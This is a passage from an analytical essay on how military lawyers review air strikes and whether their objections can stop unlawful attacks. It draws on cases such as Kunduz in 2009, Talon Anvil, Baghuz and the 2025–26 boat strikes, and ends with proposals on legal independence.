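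This gave the lawyer a good deal of power for an adviser, because a single red paddle was enough to hold up the strike. But a paddle could show only red or green. The lawyer who reviewed the warehouse could attach a condition or ask for more evidence, whereas the lawyer in Baghdad would have had to say such things aloud while the others waited with their green paddles up. A paddle also left no record of the reasons, unlike the line Montgomery wrote on his spreadsheet for each target in 1999.

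The reviewers often had to rely on people they couldn't see. An American airman quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Effective Support or Over Reliance on Airpower in Iraq?* explained that strike cells far from the front approved every strike supporting the Iraqi advance, while Iraqi troops at the front supplied most of the targets. Those troops knew the ground much better than the lawyer did, but they also wanted the strikes to go ahead.

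Military Times' *Inside the anti-Islamic State air campaign command center* (2016) described the wait for even this review as excruciating for the ground forces and their American advisers. It reported that staff plotted where each bomb would land and how far its blast would reach. In one case they brought down a communications tower near a school so that it fell away from the surrounding buildings. Pilots still broke off the attack if someone walked or drove towards the target at the last moment.

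### How the lawyer gets left out

Sometimes no lawyer reviews a strike. Jones mentions lawyers who were at the gym, in the shower or on the other side of the base when the difficult call came. Smaller headquarters near the fighting may have no lawyer, and some commanders who have one prefer to page him when they need him. Several lawyers told Jones that they had to get themselves included by introducing themselves to the other specialists and asking to sit in on meetings. Even a lawyer who is in the room may have too many strikes to review. When several operations are running at once, he has to choose which ones to focus on before he knows which of them has a legal problem.

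A commander can also bypass the review by classing a strike as self-defence. This exception exists because a platoon under fire can't wait for a distant headquarters to study the blast radius, so the officer on the spot may call for aircraft at once. But the officer who wants the strike usually also declares the emergency, and declaring one can be easier than getting the strike approved.

### Kunduz

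On the afternoon of 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters seized two fuel tankers near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan. By evening the tankers were stuck on a sandbank in the river, about seven kilometres from a German base. The base's commander, Colonel Georg Klein, feared that the Taliban would use them as bombs. Germany's federal prosecutor (the Generalbundesanwalt) set out the night's events almost minute by minute in *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010), the memorandum that closed the criminal case.

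An aircraft found the tankers at about 00:15, and within ten minutes Klein was in the operations room. At 00:48 the aircraft ran low on fuel and left. The NATO headquarters in Kabul would send a replacement only if Klein declared "troops in contact", the term for forces engaged with the enemy. He had no soldiers at the river but declared it anyway, on the ground that the tankers and the armed men around them were an imminent threat. He assumed headquarters understood what he meant. Two fighters arrived at 01:08. Klein gave the order at about 01:40, and the bombs fell at 01:49.

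ABC News' *New Allegations Against Officer Who Ordered Kunduz Air Strike* reports that this declaration let him avoid the rules for commanders whose own forces were not under acute threat. Those commanders had to consult Kabul before ordering a strike, and if civilians were at risk, only a higher NATO command in the Netherlands could approve it.

Klein didn't consult a legal adviser either, according to Buchholz, Höger and colleagues (2011), in *Die Katastrophe von Kundus*. They were members of parliament for the Left Party, which opposed the war, and their account draws on the parliamentary inquiry. The prosecutor's description of that night doesn't address this point, but his list of the people in the room when Klein returned fits their claim. It consists of the sergeant directing the aircraft, an intelligence captain and a sergeant keeping the log. According to a 2011 record of the Bundestag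 inquiry, Klein ran the strike from the special forces' cramped command post because it had more modern equipment than his own. His regular operations staff were therefore elsewhere.

A lack of time doesn't explain why no lawyer was involved. At least 75 minutes passed between Klein's return and his order, and the tankers didn't move, though he worried that the aircraft would leave again. He had also learned to act quickly. In his testimony, transcribed in the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses als 1. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2010), he quoted a German army regulation that a soldier's failure to act may weigh more heavily than a mistaken action. He added that German officers learn to act first and report afterwards.

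Klein showed some concern for civilians. Earlier that evening he had refused to bomb an abandoned German truck because a building stood 65 metres away. At the river he chose the smallest bombs offered, and he had the captain check with an informant at least seven times that only insurgents were present. The informant confirmed it each time, but Buchholz and colleagues point out that nobody asked him where he was or how he could tell insurgents from villagers. Many villagers had come for free fuel. The pilots proposed a low pass to scare people away, but Klein refused because the crowd had heard aircraft for hours and had not left.

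A lawyer might well have asked how the informant knew, and would probably have pressed for the low pass. He might also have believed the informant, as everyone else in the room did. The facts are disputed. The Local, citing *Der Spiegel*, reported that an interpreter told NATO investigators the informant had mentioned a kidnapped driver still at the scene, while the prosecutor accepted that Klein thought the drivers were gone. NATO concluded in its report that Klein had "isolated himself from the system of mutual control and collective responsibility."

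The exact death toll is unknown. According to the Business Standard's *European human rights court backs Germany over Kunduz airstrike case*, the Afghan government said 99 people died, including 30 civilians, while rights groups estimated that 60 to 70 civilians died. Buchholz and colleagues put the civilian dead above 100. The prosecutor dropped the case mainly because Klein had been convinced that no civilians were there. DW's *German probe to Kunduz airstrike was adequate, rules court* reported that the European Court of Human Rights later found the German investigation adequate. The court did not rule on whether the strike was lawful.

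### Talon Anvil

Klein used the emergency procedure for one strike, but a secret American unit called Talon Anvil reportedly used it for nearly all of its strikes. *The New York Times* revealed the unit's work in December 2021, drawing on former members and other officials. According to The New Arab's summary of the findings, *Secret US military unit 'killed civilians' in anti-IS operations in Syria, Iraq* (2021), the unit launched tens of thousands of attacks on the Islamic State between 2014 and 2019, and it claimed self-defence to skip the rules on verifying targets and move faster.

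According to The Week's summary of the *NYT* report, the cell worked in three shifts, and the senior enlisted soldier on duty, often a sergeant, could order a strike. Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, said in a radio interview broadcast by WVAS that a small group had worked out how to sidestep the safeguards and was hitting more or less whatever it wanted. The unit's records are secret, so outsiders can't count how many self-defence claims were false. Some were probably defensible, since a cell supporting an allied offensive can nearly always find a friendly force in some danger. That also makes the self-defence exception hard to police. If nearly every strike counts as an emergency, almost none gets the full review, even though the written rules haven't changed.

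### Brigades without lawyers

The US Army expects to have less time, and fewer lawyers available, in a war against China or Russia. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, told a conference in 2021 that in Afghanistan the lawyer at the map board "always got a say". He warned that in a future war they would not have 30 seconds to stand around the map. In exercises the previous autumn, the Army had used AI to find possible targets in satellite images and pass them to artillery in tens of seconds instead of tens of minutes, though a person still approved each order to fire. Breaking Defense noted that neither Murray nor the speakers after him seemed to know how the lawyer would fit in.

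Lawyers may also be too far from the commanders they advise. An enemy with good sensors can find a headquarters by its radio signals, and Bankson and Medici write that the staff then have only a few minutes to get away before the shells arrive. Commanders therefore want small, scattered command posts. When an Army corps tried this in an exercise, it didn't have enough lawyers to send one with each decision-maker. If the radios fail, a commander without a lawyer at the same post can't get legal advice.

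Major Matthew Smith reports in *Empowering Army Leaders* (2026) that brigade lawyers at the National Training Center are rarely in the tactical command post, which controls much of the fighting, and are often in the main post or even in the rear. His source is a November 2024 telephone interview with one of the centre's legal observers. The claim deserves to be taken seriously because an observer sees many brigades pass through, but it is an impression rather than a count.

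Smith wants to train leaders at every level to apply the law without a lawyer. His diagram of the present system runs from the sensor through the lawyer at the command post to the gun, and his diagram of the proposed system omits the lawyer. Bankson and Medici likewise expect speed and delegation to end up "practically eliminating an attorney from dynamic legal reviews." They recommend teaching the law the way the Army teaches marksmanship, well before first contact with the enemy. None of them wants to abolish military lawyers, who would do much of the teaching. Smith admits that current training is inadequate for this and that the Army would need more lawyers to improve it.

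Better training would help an officer who doesn't know the rules more than one who knows them but has the facts wrong. A recruit on the range can see where he missed, but an officer who misjudges a crowd may never find out. Klein's example weakens the case for training, because he knew that he had to spare civilians and took several steps to do so. He lacked somebody with no stake in the strike to question his picture of the sandbank. Smith quotes a brigade commander who couldn't think of a single question he would have for a lawyer who had done the job beforehand. That is a compliment to the lawyer, but the danger comes from questions the commander doesn't think to ask.

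The proposal is part of a wider effort, which Modirzadeh (2025) traces in *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* through military documents and conversations with legal advisers. Some American military lawyers believe that two decades of counterterrorism led people to expect more restraint than the law requires. They want commanders in a major war to have all the discretion the law allows, without the extra limits of policy. General Charles Pede, then the Army's Judge Advocate General, or senior lawyer, said in 2020 that such a war would be "violent, vicious, and fast" and that the United States must not tie its own hands. Modirzadeh argues that this effort would do much more than clarify the law, and would lead to far more civilian deaths. Its supporters can fairly reply that a commander fighting for his army's survival can't work under rules written for hunting a few insurgents. Still, looser orders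 leave more to the judgement of the officer on the spot, who under the proposal would not have a lawyer.

### Do urgent strikes kill more civilians?

Urgent strikes probably cause more civilian casualties than planned ones, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the hurried review. The Human Rights Watch investigation that Jones cites points to a difference. According to the investigative journalism network GIJN, *The New York Times* examined more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the war against the Islamic State and blamed "rushed and imprecise targeting", among other things. GIJN's summary doesn't separate urgent strikes from planned ones. The New Arab reports that Talon Anvil's strikes caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of similar missions in Afghanistan, but the two sets of strikes came from different wars as well as different approval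 processes.

The trouble is that urgent strikes differ from planned ones in more than speed. Many of them support troops who are already fighting, often in streets full of people, whereas planners can choose an isolated building and bomb it at night. Suppose that civilians die in 1 per cent of strikes outside towns and 10 per cent of strikes inside them, however long the review takes. A force carries out 1,000 strikes of each kind:

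| Invented example | Outside towns | Inside towns | Strikes that kill civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 900 | 100 | 19 |
| Urgent | 200 | 800 | 82 |

The urgent strikes look more than four times as deadly, although in this example the length of the review made no difference at all.

The categories are also unreliable. American figures are hard to split by type of strike, and a unit that calls its attacks self-defence will count some strikes as urgent that did not need to be. Those strikes may be the ones most likely to have failed a proper review. Because planned targets that lawyers reject are not bombed, they don't appear in the casualty figures.

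Comparing only strikes in similar places with equally good intelligence would overcorrect for these differences, because poor intelligence is partly a result of the hurry. If the drone crew could follow the truck for another hour, it might see the driver stop to pick up his children. A study that compared the strike only with others based on equally poor intelligence would leave out the harm caused by not waiting.

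## What happens when the lawyer objects

Suppose the commander in the warehouse example wants to drop the large bomb at noon. The lawyer says this would be unlawful, because the rockets will still be there after dark, when the clinic is nearly empty. What happens next depends on the country and on who owns the aircraft.

### Four kinds of legal advice

An American commander may order a strike over the lawyer's objection. A former commander told The Economist that a lawyer reviewing targets explains the consequences but doesn't forbid anything, and that "the ultimate lawyer is the commander." The Ukrainian news site Hvylya relayed the remark in March 2026. The remark fits Article 82, which leaves commanders free to ignore legal advice.

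A stricter system would require the commander to explain in writing why the lawyer was wrong, or refer the dispute to a higher headquarters, before going ahead. American practice has some of this. According to *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, a Just Security essay by two former government lawyers, lawyers at the regional commands have in recent decades been able to consult Pentagon lawyers closely even when events were moving fast. A disagreement at a command in Florida can therefore reach Washington before a strike. But a commander who can reject the lawyer's advice can also proceed without waiting for a second opinion.

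A military can also require someone's agreement before a strike, as with the table tennis paddles in Baghdad. Allies have a firmer version, the "red card", which lets a coalition member withhold its own forces, bases or fuel from a strike it considers unlawful or unwise.

Benjamin Lambeth describes uses of the red card in *Air Power Against Terror* (2005), a history of the Afghan air war that RAND prepared for the Air Force command that fought it. American bombers were flying from Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, and the British government insisted on approving their targets. Its refusals sometimes came so late that they disrupted the day's schedule. More than once, the British also used the red card against strikes on enemy leaders because the American aircraft had just refuelled from a British tanker. The senior British officer at Central Command, Air Marshal Jock Stirrup,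 could approve some targets himself but often had to consult the attorney general in London first. Officials in London eventually gave him more authority because they were tired of being woken at four in the morning.

The red card is powerful because the ally controls something the strike needs. It gives the people at the target less protection, since the Americans could send an aircraft that had not taken on British fuel. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether an ally refused for legal or policy reasons.

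Israel is the usual example of a binding legal ruling. Its armed forces describe the Military Advocate General's legal opinions as binding on commanders, and they keep legal advisers outside the chain of command of the officers they advise. An Israeli commander who is told that a planned strike is unlawful is supposed to drop it or get a more senior lawyer to change the opinion. Yet Jones writes in his Lieber Institute essay that the American and Israeli lawyers he interviewed have no formal power to permit or deny strikes. The two statements are compatible if the lawyer's opinion settles what the law is and the commander still decides whether to attack. It is less clear whether a junior lawyer's spoken objection during an urgent strike binds a commander as firmly as the Advocate General's written opinion.

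A binding ruling can also be wrong, and the binding rule does not protect civilians if the lawyer mistakenly clears a strike. In 2002 the Israeli air force dropped a one-tonne bomb on Gaza to kill one militant leader and killed thirteen civilians, eight of them children. Jones cites the strike as a mistake by lawyers and commanders.

The United States also has binding legal opinions, but they come from above the military lawyers. An executive order of February 2025 makes the President's and the Attorney General's opinions on the law "controlling on all employees" of the executive branch. A Justice Department opinion may well bind a judge advocate, whose own objection doesn't bind the commander.

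### Why commanders usually listen

One risk for an American commander who overrides a lawyer is prosecution. If the attack is unlawful, he can be charged with a war crime, and his best defence is often that he misunderstood the facts. That defence worked for Colonel Klein after Kunduz, but it would have been much weaker if a lawyer had told him that night that the crowd probably included villagers.

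Prosecutions are rare, so the threat is smaller than it sounds. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, also in Kunduz. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. But a commander can't be sure of such leniency, and an official reprimand can end a career. A written objection adds to the danger, because an investigator can read it years later.

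The lawyer can also bypass the commander and take a question or objection to senior lawyers through the legal technical channel. A division's lawyer who objects to a strike can call the corps lawyer, who may tell the corps commander. The division commander then has to explain himself to his superior. This works when there are days to spare, as with the warehouse, but not when a truck will be among houses in ten minutes.

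The commander also needs other people to carry out the strike. Under American doctrine, officers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, a rule that Shulkitas (2026) calls clear in *The Discipline of Refusal*. A pilot who knows that the lawyer has objected has a reason to ask whether the order is manifestly unlawful. But the threshold is high, and a pilot could hardly say that the noon strike meets it when honest lawyers might disagree about the strike. By contrast, the Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to shoot shipwrecked sailors as an example of a clearly illegal order.

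Some of the lawyer's influence comes from commanders wanting approval and moral reassurance, rather than from fear of the consequences. American and Israeli lawyers repeatedly told Jones that commanders asked them "can we go ahead?", as if asking permission. One said his advice had an "almost divine power" to make a commander hesitate. A senior Air Force lawyer felt more like a chaplain, because commanders came to him for moral absolution as well as advice. This gives lawyers considerable power that no regulation mentions, but it also gives commanders a reason to prefer lawyers who reassure them readily.

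### Mullah Omar, October 2001

The best-known strike that an American lawyer is supposed to have stopped was aimed at the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, on the first night of the Afghan war. Deptula remembers a judge advocate pointing out the danger to a neighbouring mud hut. Other accounts differ on what she said, and some don't mention her.

Seymour Hersh first reported the story within days, in The New Yorker. According to VOA's summary, General Tommy Franks of Central Command did not strike at once because he had received legal advice against targeting Omar. Buncombe (2001), in *CIA 'had the opportunity, but not the authority'*, describes two obstacles from Hersh's article. The CIA was controlling the armed drone that found the convoy, but nobody there had authority to fire. Omar then went into a building, and Franks said there was a second legal obstacle to bombing it. He had the drone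 fire at the vehicles parked outside to see who came out. Omar had gone by the time Navy jets destroyed the building. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, reportedly furious in private, declined to discuss the story directly but told reporters that it was practically impossible to know by name who was on the ground.

Lambeth's account in the RAND history relies mainly on newspaper reports from the following months. In it, Franks was inclined to approve the attack based on the drone's video. His judge advocate suggested that the convoy might be a trick to provoke civilian deaths and raised the rules of engagement, and Franks hesitated. Analysts couldn't agree whether the building was a mosque or a house. The rules also required Washington's approval, which Rumsfeld gave immediately, but by then the man they took for Omar had disappeared. Lambeth also reports legal concerns that killing a "foreign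 leader" might count as assassination and that Central Command's lawyers had never reviewed the drone's missile as a weapon.

Two later accounts explain the failure to kill Mullah Omar without relying on the lawyer. *How We Missed Mullah Omar* (Whittle, 2014) traces Franks's caution to the President and Rumsfeld, who had told him before the war that civilian deaths were a strategic issue. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (Woods, 2015) blames confusion over who controlled the drone. Its missile killed several bodyguards, and the generals running the air war did not know who had ordered the strike. Deptula told Woods that jets with 1,000-pound bombs were two minutes away, but Whittle reports that a fresh set of jets arrived almost an hour after Deptula asked for a direct line to the CIA. If those were the first available, some of the delay came from waiting for jets rather than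 for approval.

The lawyer probably raised concerns, since Deptula and the early reports agree that she did. There is no good evidence that she forbade the strike, and Lambeth insists that Franks "invariably" made such decisions himself. But Omar could leave at any moment, so taking even a few minutes to resolve her concerns could prevent the strike just as a refusal would.

Some of the doubts were weak, too. Omar led the enemy's forces, and the law of armed conflict allows an attack on an enemy commander. It was fair to ask whether the missile was a lawful weapon, but somebody should have answered that before the drone took off. Lambeth asks why nobody had settled such matters in the three weeks before the bombing began.

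### The convoy

Jones's book *The War Lawyers* describes the opposite case, which he summarises in his Lieber Institute essay. A commander in Afghanistan wanted to strike a convoy. His legal adviser says he made it "crystal clear" that the strike should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander ordered it anyway. The vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians who had nothing to do with the fighting.

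This is the lawyer's account alone, and the commander might remember a more hesitant warning or better intelligence. People tend to recall their advice as clearer than it was, especially when events have proved them right. Still, the American system permits what the account describes. Everything that normally makes commanders listen was present to some degree, but it didn't sway a commander who had made up his mind. The objection rested on facts that another observer could have checked, so a short call to a higher headquarters might have saved the people in the convoy.

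Jones also heard that commanders often tell lawyers to "stay in their lane" when the advice is unwelcome, which suggests that the lawyer is interfering in tactics. But a lawyer can't apply the rule on distinction without asking who is in the vehicles, and the commander may regard that as an intelligence matter.

### Baghuz

On 18 March 2019 American aircraft bombed a crowd at Baghuz, the last village the Islamic State held in Syria. The New York Times revealed in November 2021 that a secret special operations task force had called in the strike as self-defence for its Syrian allies. The lawyers at the air operations centre in Qatar therefore had no chance to object beforehand. Staff there were watching through a drone's camera and saw women and children in the crowd.

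Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer at the centre, ordered the units involved to keep their video and other evidence. He reported the strike up his chain of command as a possible war crime that needed an independent investigation. He also told the Air Force's criminal investigators, who showed little interest, and then the Pentagon's inspector general. According to the newspaper, the inspector general's report stalled and all mentions of the strike were removed from it. Korsak finally wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee, saying he was risking retaliation by doing so.

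After the article appeared, the Defense Secretary ordered a review by General Michael Garrett. The review concluded in May 2022 that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians and wounded 15 civilians. Central Command had earlier said that about 80 people died and that it could not tell whether some 60 of them were civilians. Garrett found no violation of the law of war, because the officer who called in the strike had tried to distinguish fighters from civilians and believed no civilians were there. But he found that several headquarters had mishandled the reporting and investigation.

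Garrett may be right about the law, but he was reviewing his own armed forces three years later, and his count of fighters is hard for outsiders to check. Korsak was right to ask for an investigation, whatever Garrett concluded. He could turn to senior lawyers, criminal investigators and an inspector general, but he got a full answer only after a newspaper reported on the strike.

### The boat strikes

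Unlike the three earlier cases, which concern single targets, the fourth concerns a whole campaign. On 2 September 2025, American forces killed eleven people in the Caribbean on a boat that the government said was carrying drugs. They have since attacked many more boats there and in the eastern Pacific, and had killed 234 people by the end of September 2026, according to Klasfeld's *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (2026).

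The senior judge advocate at Southern Command, which is responsible for the region, reportedly objected to the strikes on alleged drug boats before they began. The Independent's *Top military lawyer raised concerns about Trump’s ‘drug boat’ strikes*, relaying an NBC News report, names him as Marine Colonel Paul Meagher. In August 2025 he reportedly warned that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings and could expose those who carried them out to prosecution. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes the legal opinions that the executive branch follows, overruled him, according to Raw Story's summary of the NBC report, which cites six sources.

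The Pentagon denies this. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that no Pentagon lawyer "with knowledge of these operations" had raised concerns with attorneys in the chain of command about the strikes so far. His statement might not cover a lawyer whom the planners had kept out. An anonymous official told The Washington Post that neither the Pentagon's lawyers nor a restricted panel of government lawyers had dissented. But according to a Just Security essay on the lawyers' professional duties, the same article reported that lawyers who raised concerns had lost their posts. The essay also raises the question of whether military lawyers were instructed to answer only certain questions and to take the facts as given.

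Outsiders had suspected something like this from the start. Officials told The Intercept (2025) in the week of the first strike that any lawyer involved must have been ignored or pressured, or must have given in. Maurer (2025), in *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?*, thought that judge advocates would probably have advised against it. They all inferred this from how weak the legal case looked, and had not taken part in the deliberations.

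The subject of the objection matters. A secret Justice Department memorandum reportedly justifies the strikes by saying the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and relies on the President's assertions for this. If there is such a conflict, a boat crew may be a lawful target, and the lawyer can go on to the usual checks. If there isn't, the crew are criminal suspects, and shooting them from the air is a killing without trial. Even a perfect review of distinction and proportionality would not help then, because it would apply the wrong body of law.

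Officials in Washington normally decide whether the country goes to war. The two former government lawyers writing for Just Security say that senior lawyers from the White House, the Pentagon, the State and Justice Departments and the intelligence agencies would usually review such a plan together. They would ask whether the country had a valid claim of self-defence and whether Congress or the Constitution gave the President authority to act. It is therefore not unusual in itself for officials in Washington to overrule a colonel in Miami on this question. But if the reports are accurate, it was unusual that the colonel and his colleagues in the Pentagon had no meaningful part in the review, and that the reasoning was kept from the public.

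In September 2026 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, found that the Pentagon had treated the memorandum as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes. The quotation comes from *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (ACLU, 2026), a press release by one of the organisations suing to publish the document. Engelmayer ordered the government to let him read the memorandum in private. *U.S. Judge Demands Identification of Those with Access to Military Strike Justification Report* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that in October he also ordered the government to tell him who had reviewed it. The case is about secrecy, so it won't decide whether the strikes are lawful.

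In the boat strike of 2 September, the first missile left two survivors in the water. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, ordered a second strike that killed them. Before giving the order, he asked his senior lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, for advice, according to Common Dreams, which draws on The Intercept's reporting. Her answer is not public. Fox News' *Did a military lawyer witness the Venezuela 'double tap' boat strike?* also cites an ABC News report that a military lawyer was present.

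An American official argued that the survivors' waving was not a two-armed gesture of surrender. A member of Congress who had seen the video told The Intercept (2025) that they looked shipwrecked and that at least one waved both arms. Eugene Fidell, a former Coast Guard lawyer who now studies military justice at Yale, said that people wave to attract attention and that the Americans should have rescued the survivors. The law protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, whether or not they formally surrender, so their protection does not depend on how many arms they wave.

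Hamaguchi may have objected, cleared the strike, or answered a narrower question than the one that mattered. The commander ignored his lawyer if she objected, whereas clearance would mean the legal review failed. Without a record of her advice, outsiders cannot tell which problem needs fixing.

### Do lawyers stop force or license it?

Some critics think the lawyer's main effect is to make killing easier, so it is a mistake to look for a veto. They can cite military officers and lawyers in support. In the decades after Vietnam, some officers saw operational law as a chance for "force-multiplication". In *Gen Deptula Remarks for National Security Law Conference* (2023), Deptula said that judge advocates must "enable commanders for mission accomplishment" and called them an essential link in the chain that ends with a dead enemy. One lawyer told Jones that his advice should "maximise the space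 for the commander to make a decision". Another thought his support was a vital part of getting human beings to kill other human beings for the state.

Critics argue that "no legal objection" makes a doubtful strike look respectable. It lets the commander cite the lawyer's approval, while the lawyer can say the decision was the commander's. The small number of recorded refusals seems to support this criticism. Deptula could recall only one from the whole Gulf War, when a lawyer's objection spared a statue.

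Judge advocates reply that refusals are the wrong thing to count, because most objections change the plan early. In a hypothetical case, a staff drafts 100 targets and the lawyer raises problems with 30. The planners fix 25 of these by choosing a smaller bomb or a later hour, and drop another 4. They disagree with the lawyer about the last one, which goes to the commander with his objection. The commander's log lists 96 targets and one objection, so the lawyer appears to have approved 99 per cent of them, although he questioned 30 per cent of the drafts.

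There is some evidence that staff hold back targets they expect to be rejected. In the Afghan campaign, the air staff became wary of proposing targets that they thought headquarters would turn down. Their commander, General Charles Wald, had to remind them almost daily that they were there "because of dead Americans." Some of the targets they didn't propose may have been lawful. Central Command also chose bombs to avoid damage to the surroundings. According to the RAND history, if a building required a 2,000-pound bomb but headquarters thought that too dangerous, the air staff had to use a smaller one. But this caution reflected a general fear of civilian casualties, which came from the President down, and can't be attributed to the lawyers alone.

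The log alone can't confirm the early-objection argument, because a lawyer who read nothing and objected once would produce the same log as one who objected early, while the plans were being drafted. Telling them apart would require comparing the first drafts with the final plans, and the armed forces don't publish their drafts.

Both sides are describing the same work. Moving the warehouse strike from noon to night saves an estimated 35 people from death or injury, but it also lets the commander carry out a strike that might otherwise have been unlawful. The patients in the clinic are clearly better off. The critics' case is strongest when someone above the lawyer has already decided the main question, such as whether there is a war. If there isn't one, a lawyer who makes each boat strike a little more careful improves very little, and his presence makes the campaign look more lawful than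 it is.

### What a working veto needs

Six conditions must hold for a lawyer's objection to reliably stop an unlawful strike. The lawyer doesn't need a formal veto, since American lawyers have often stopped strikes without one.

The lawyer needs access to the facts, including those that others would prefer to treat as settled. In the warehouse case, the lawyer needs to be able to question the informant's handler and see the date on the satellite picture. A lawyer who has to assume that the boat carries drugs and that the country is at war can only check whether the conclusion follows from those assumptions.

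The lawyer also needs the power to delay a strike until somebody answers his question. Delay can do harm, as the Omar case shows, and a lawyer who could hold up any strike indefinitely would in effect be the commander. His power to delay should therefore depend on how much harm waiting would do. The warehouse strike can wait until tomorrow without harm. The strike on the truck can wait only until the truck reaches the houses, and a platoon under fire can't wait at all.

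When the lawyer objects, a named person must answer the objection. The commander need not agree, but should have to put on lasting record who is overruling the lawyer and why. In an urgent strike, one sentence on a recorded line would be enough. An investigator can check an answer such as "I have positive identification from the second drone." The commander in Jones's convoy case might still have given the order, but he would have had to say who he thought was in the vehicles.

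A lawyer who objects needs a way to reach someone outside the command who has no stake in the strike and can act on the objection. Korsak had several channels, but none produced a full public answer for more than two years. In the boat strikes, the technical channel led up towards the Justice Department office that had declared the campaign lawful. The former government lawyers writing for Just Security recall that the executive branch also ignored its military lawyers in the early 2000s, when they objected to the legal memoranda on torture. When the order comes from the top of the executive branch, only Congress, the courts or an independent inspector can help.

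Somebody also has to be personally liable for going ahead. Maurer (2026), in *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable*, sets out how a future administration could decide whom to prosecute for the boat strikes, and how difficult this would be. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity for official acts, and it is unclear whether any of that protection extends to their subordinates. A secret opinion that the strikes are lawful also gives everyone involved a document to cite in their defence. Lawyers who knowingly approve a crime should be liable, but honest mistakes must not be punished only when they favour the strike. Otherwise lawyers will be safest objecting to everything, and commanders will stop asking for their advice.

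Finally, nobody should be able to replace the lawyer without a record. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that officers must be able to raise legal concerns without fear of retaliation. This has become more urgent since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Commanders sometimes have good reasons to change lawyers, and a rule against it would protect bad lawyers. But the record should include the reason for the change, and any open objection should pass to the successor with the file. Otherwise, a commander whose lawyer objects to bombing the warehouse at noon could wait for a different lawyer to come on shift.

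## What protects or weakens a military lawyer's independence

A military lawyer who objects to a strike will probably still be working for the same commander the next month. In the Army, the commander or the chief of staff ordinarily writes the yearly report on a command's senior lawyer, and promotion boards read it. Most officers get glowing reports, so a lukewarm one can end a career even if nobody mentions the objection.

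Other parts of the personnel system give the lawyer some protection. Senior lawyers write most of the performance reports on junior lawyers. In the Army, Navy and Air Force, judge advocates compete for promotion with one another, not with pilots or infantry officers. Each service's legal branch also decides where to post its lawyers, so a commander who wants a more agreeable lawyer normally has to ask other lawyers to assign one.

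A Judge Advocate General heads the legal corps of each military branch and recruits, trains and equips its lawyers. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025), a primer by a former military appeals judge and three retired senior judge advocates, explains that these officers do not advise field commanders on operations. Orders to fight run from the President through the Secretary of Defense to the regional commanders. Firing a Judge Advocate General therefore removes no one from the targeting cell, but it may change who serves there in two years' time and what those lawyers think happens to people who object.

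A military lawyer's client is the Department of Defense, not the commander, as Maurer (2025) explains in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*. The lawyer in the warehouse case can therefore take the dispute to more senior lawyers without betraying a client. This protection is much weaker if the doubtful order comes from the head of the department, who also speaks for the client. Judge advocates still answer to one authority outside the Pentagon, the state bar that licenses them, and must follow its rules of conduct.

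### The law against interference

Three statutes protect military lawyers' advice. Under the Army's, reproduced in FindLaw's *10 U.S.C. § 7037*, no "officer or employee of the Department of Defense may interfere with" the Judge Advocate General's ability to give independent legal advice to the Army's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. A second clause extends this protection to judge advocates who advise commanders in military units. Section 8088 does the same for the Navy and section 9037 for the Air Force. A similar rule covers the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose office conducted the second legal review of the most sensitive Kosovo targets.

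These clauses came out of a dispute over torture. After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers in the White House and the Justice Department advised the CIA and the Pentagon that they could legally torture detainees. *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, recounts that several of the services' top lawyers warned against it. In 2003 the Air Force's civilian secretary also tried to put the service's uniformed lawyers under its general counsel, a political appointee. Senator Lindsey Graham, himself an Air Force lawyer, said he did not want military lawyers "to answer unnecessarily to political appointees", and Congress passed the clauses in October 2004. When President George W. Bush signed them, he stated that military lawyers would still have to follow the legal conclusions of the administration's lawyers.

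The clauses do not define interference or set a penalty for it. A general who orders his lawyer to rewrite an opinion is plainly interfering, but it is less clear whether holding a meeting without her counts. The clauses also bind only people in the Department of Defense, so the President or the Attorney General can still settle a legal question without the military lawyers' agreement. President Trump's executive order of February 2025 relies on this power.

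The largest gap is removal, because the clauses protect the advice but not the adviser's job. Suppose a Judge Advocate General sends the Defense Secretary an unwelcome memorandum on Monday and the secretary fires her on Tuesday. The wording supports a narrow reading, in which he has not interfered with her advice because she had already given it. It also supports a broader one, in which he has interfered with her successor's advice, because the successor now knows that such a memorandum can get its author fired.

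Congress set more detailed rules for selecting these officers. A board of officers must recommend the candidate, but the law requires the board to follow the usual promotion procedures only "insofar as practicable".

### What lawyers say they rely on

Laura Dickinson, an American law professor, studied how these arrangements work in practice in *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), an article in the American Journal of International Law. She interviewed about twenty judge advocates at length, all of whom had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, and compared their accounts with research on how large organisations get their staff to follow rules. She found that four features of the organisation mattered: the lawyers worked alongside the troops they advised; they knew the rules and believed in them; they could take a dispute to their own hierarchy, which was separate from the commander's;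 and they had some influence over whether rule-breakers were punished, because the same corps runs military justice.

The first and third features partly work against each other. A lawyer who eats with the staff hears about plans early, but may find it harder to object to a friend's plan. The separate hierarchy makes objecting easier because he also needs the good opinion of colleagues and superiors elsewhere.

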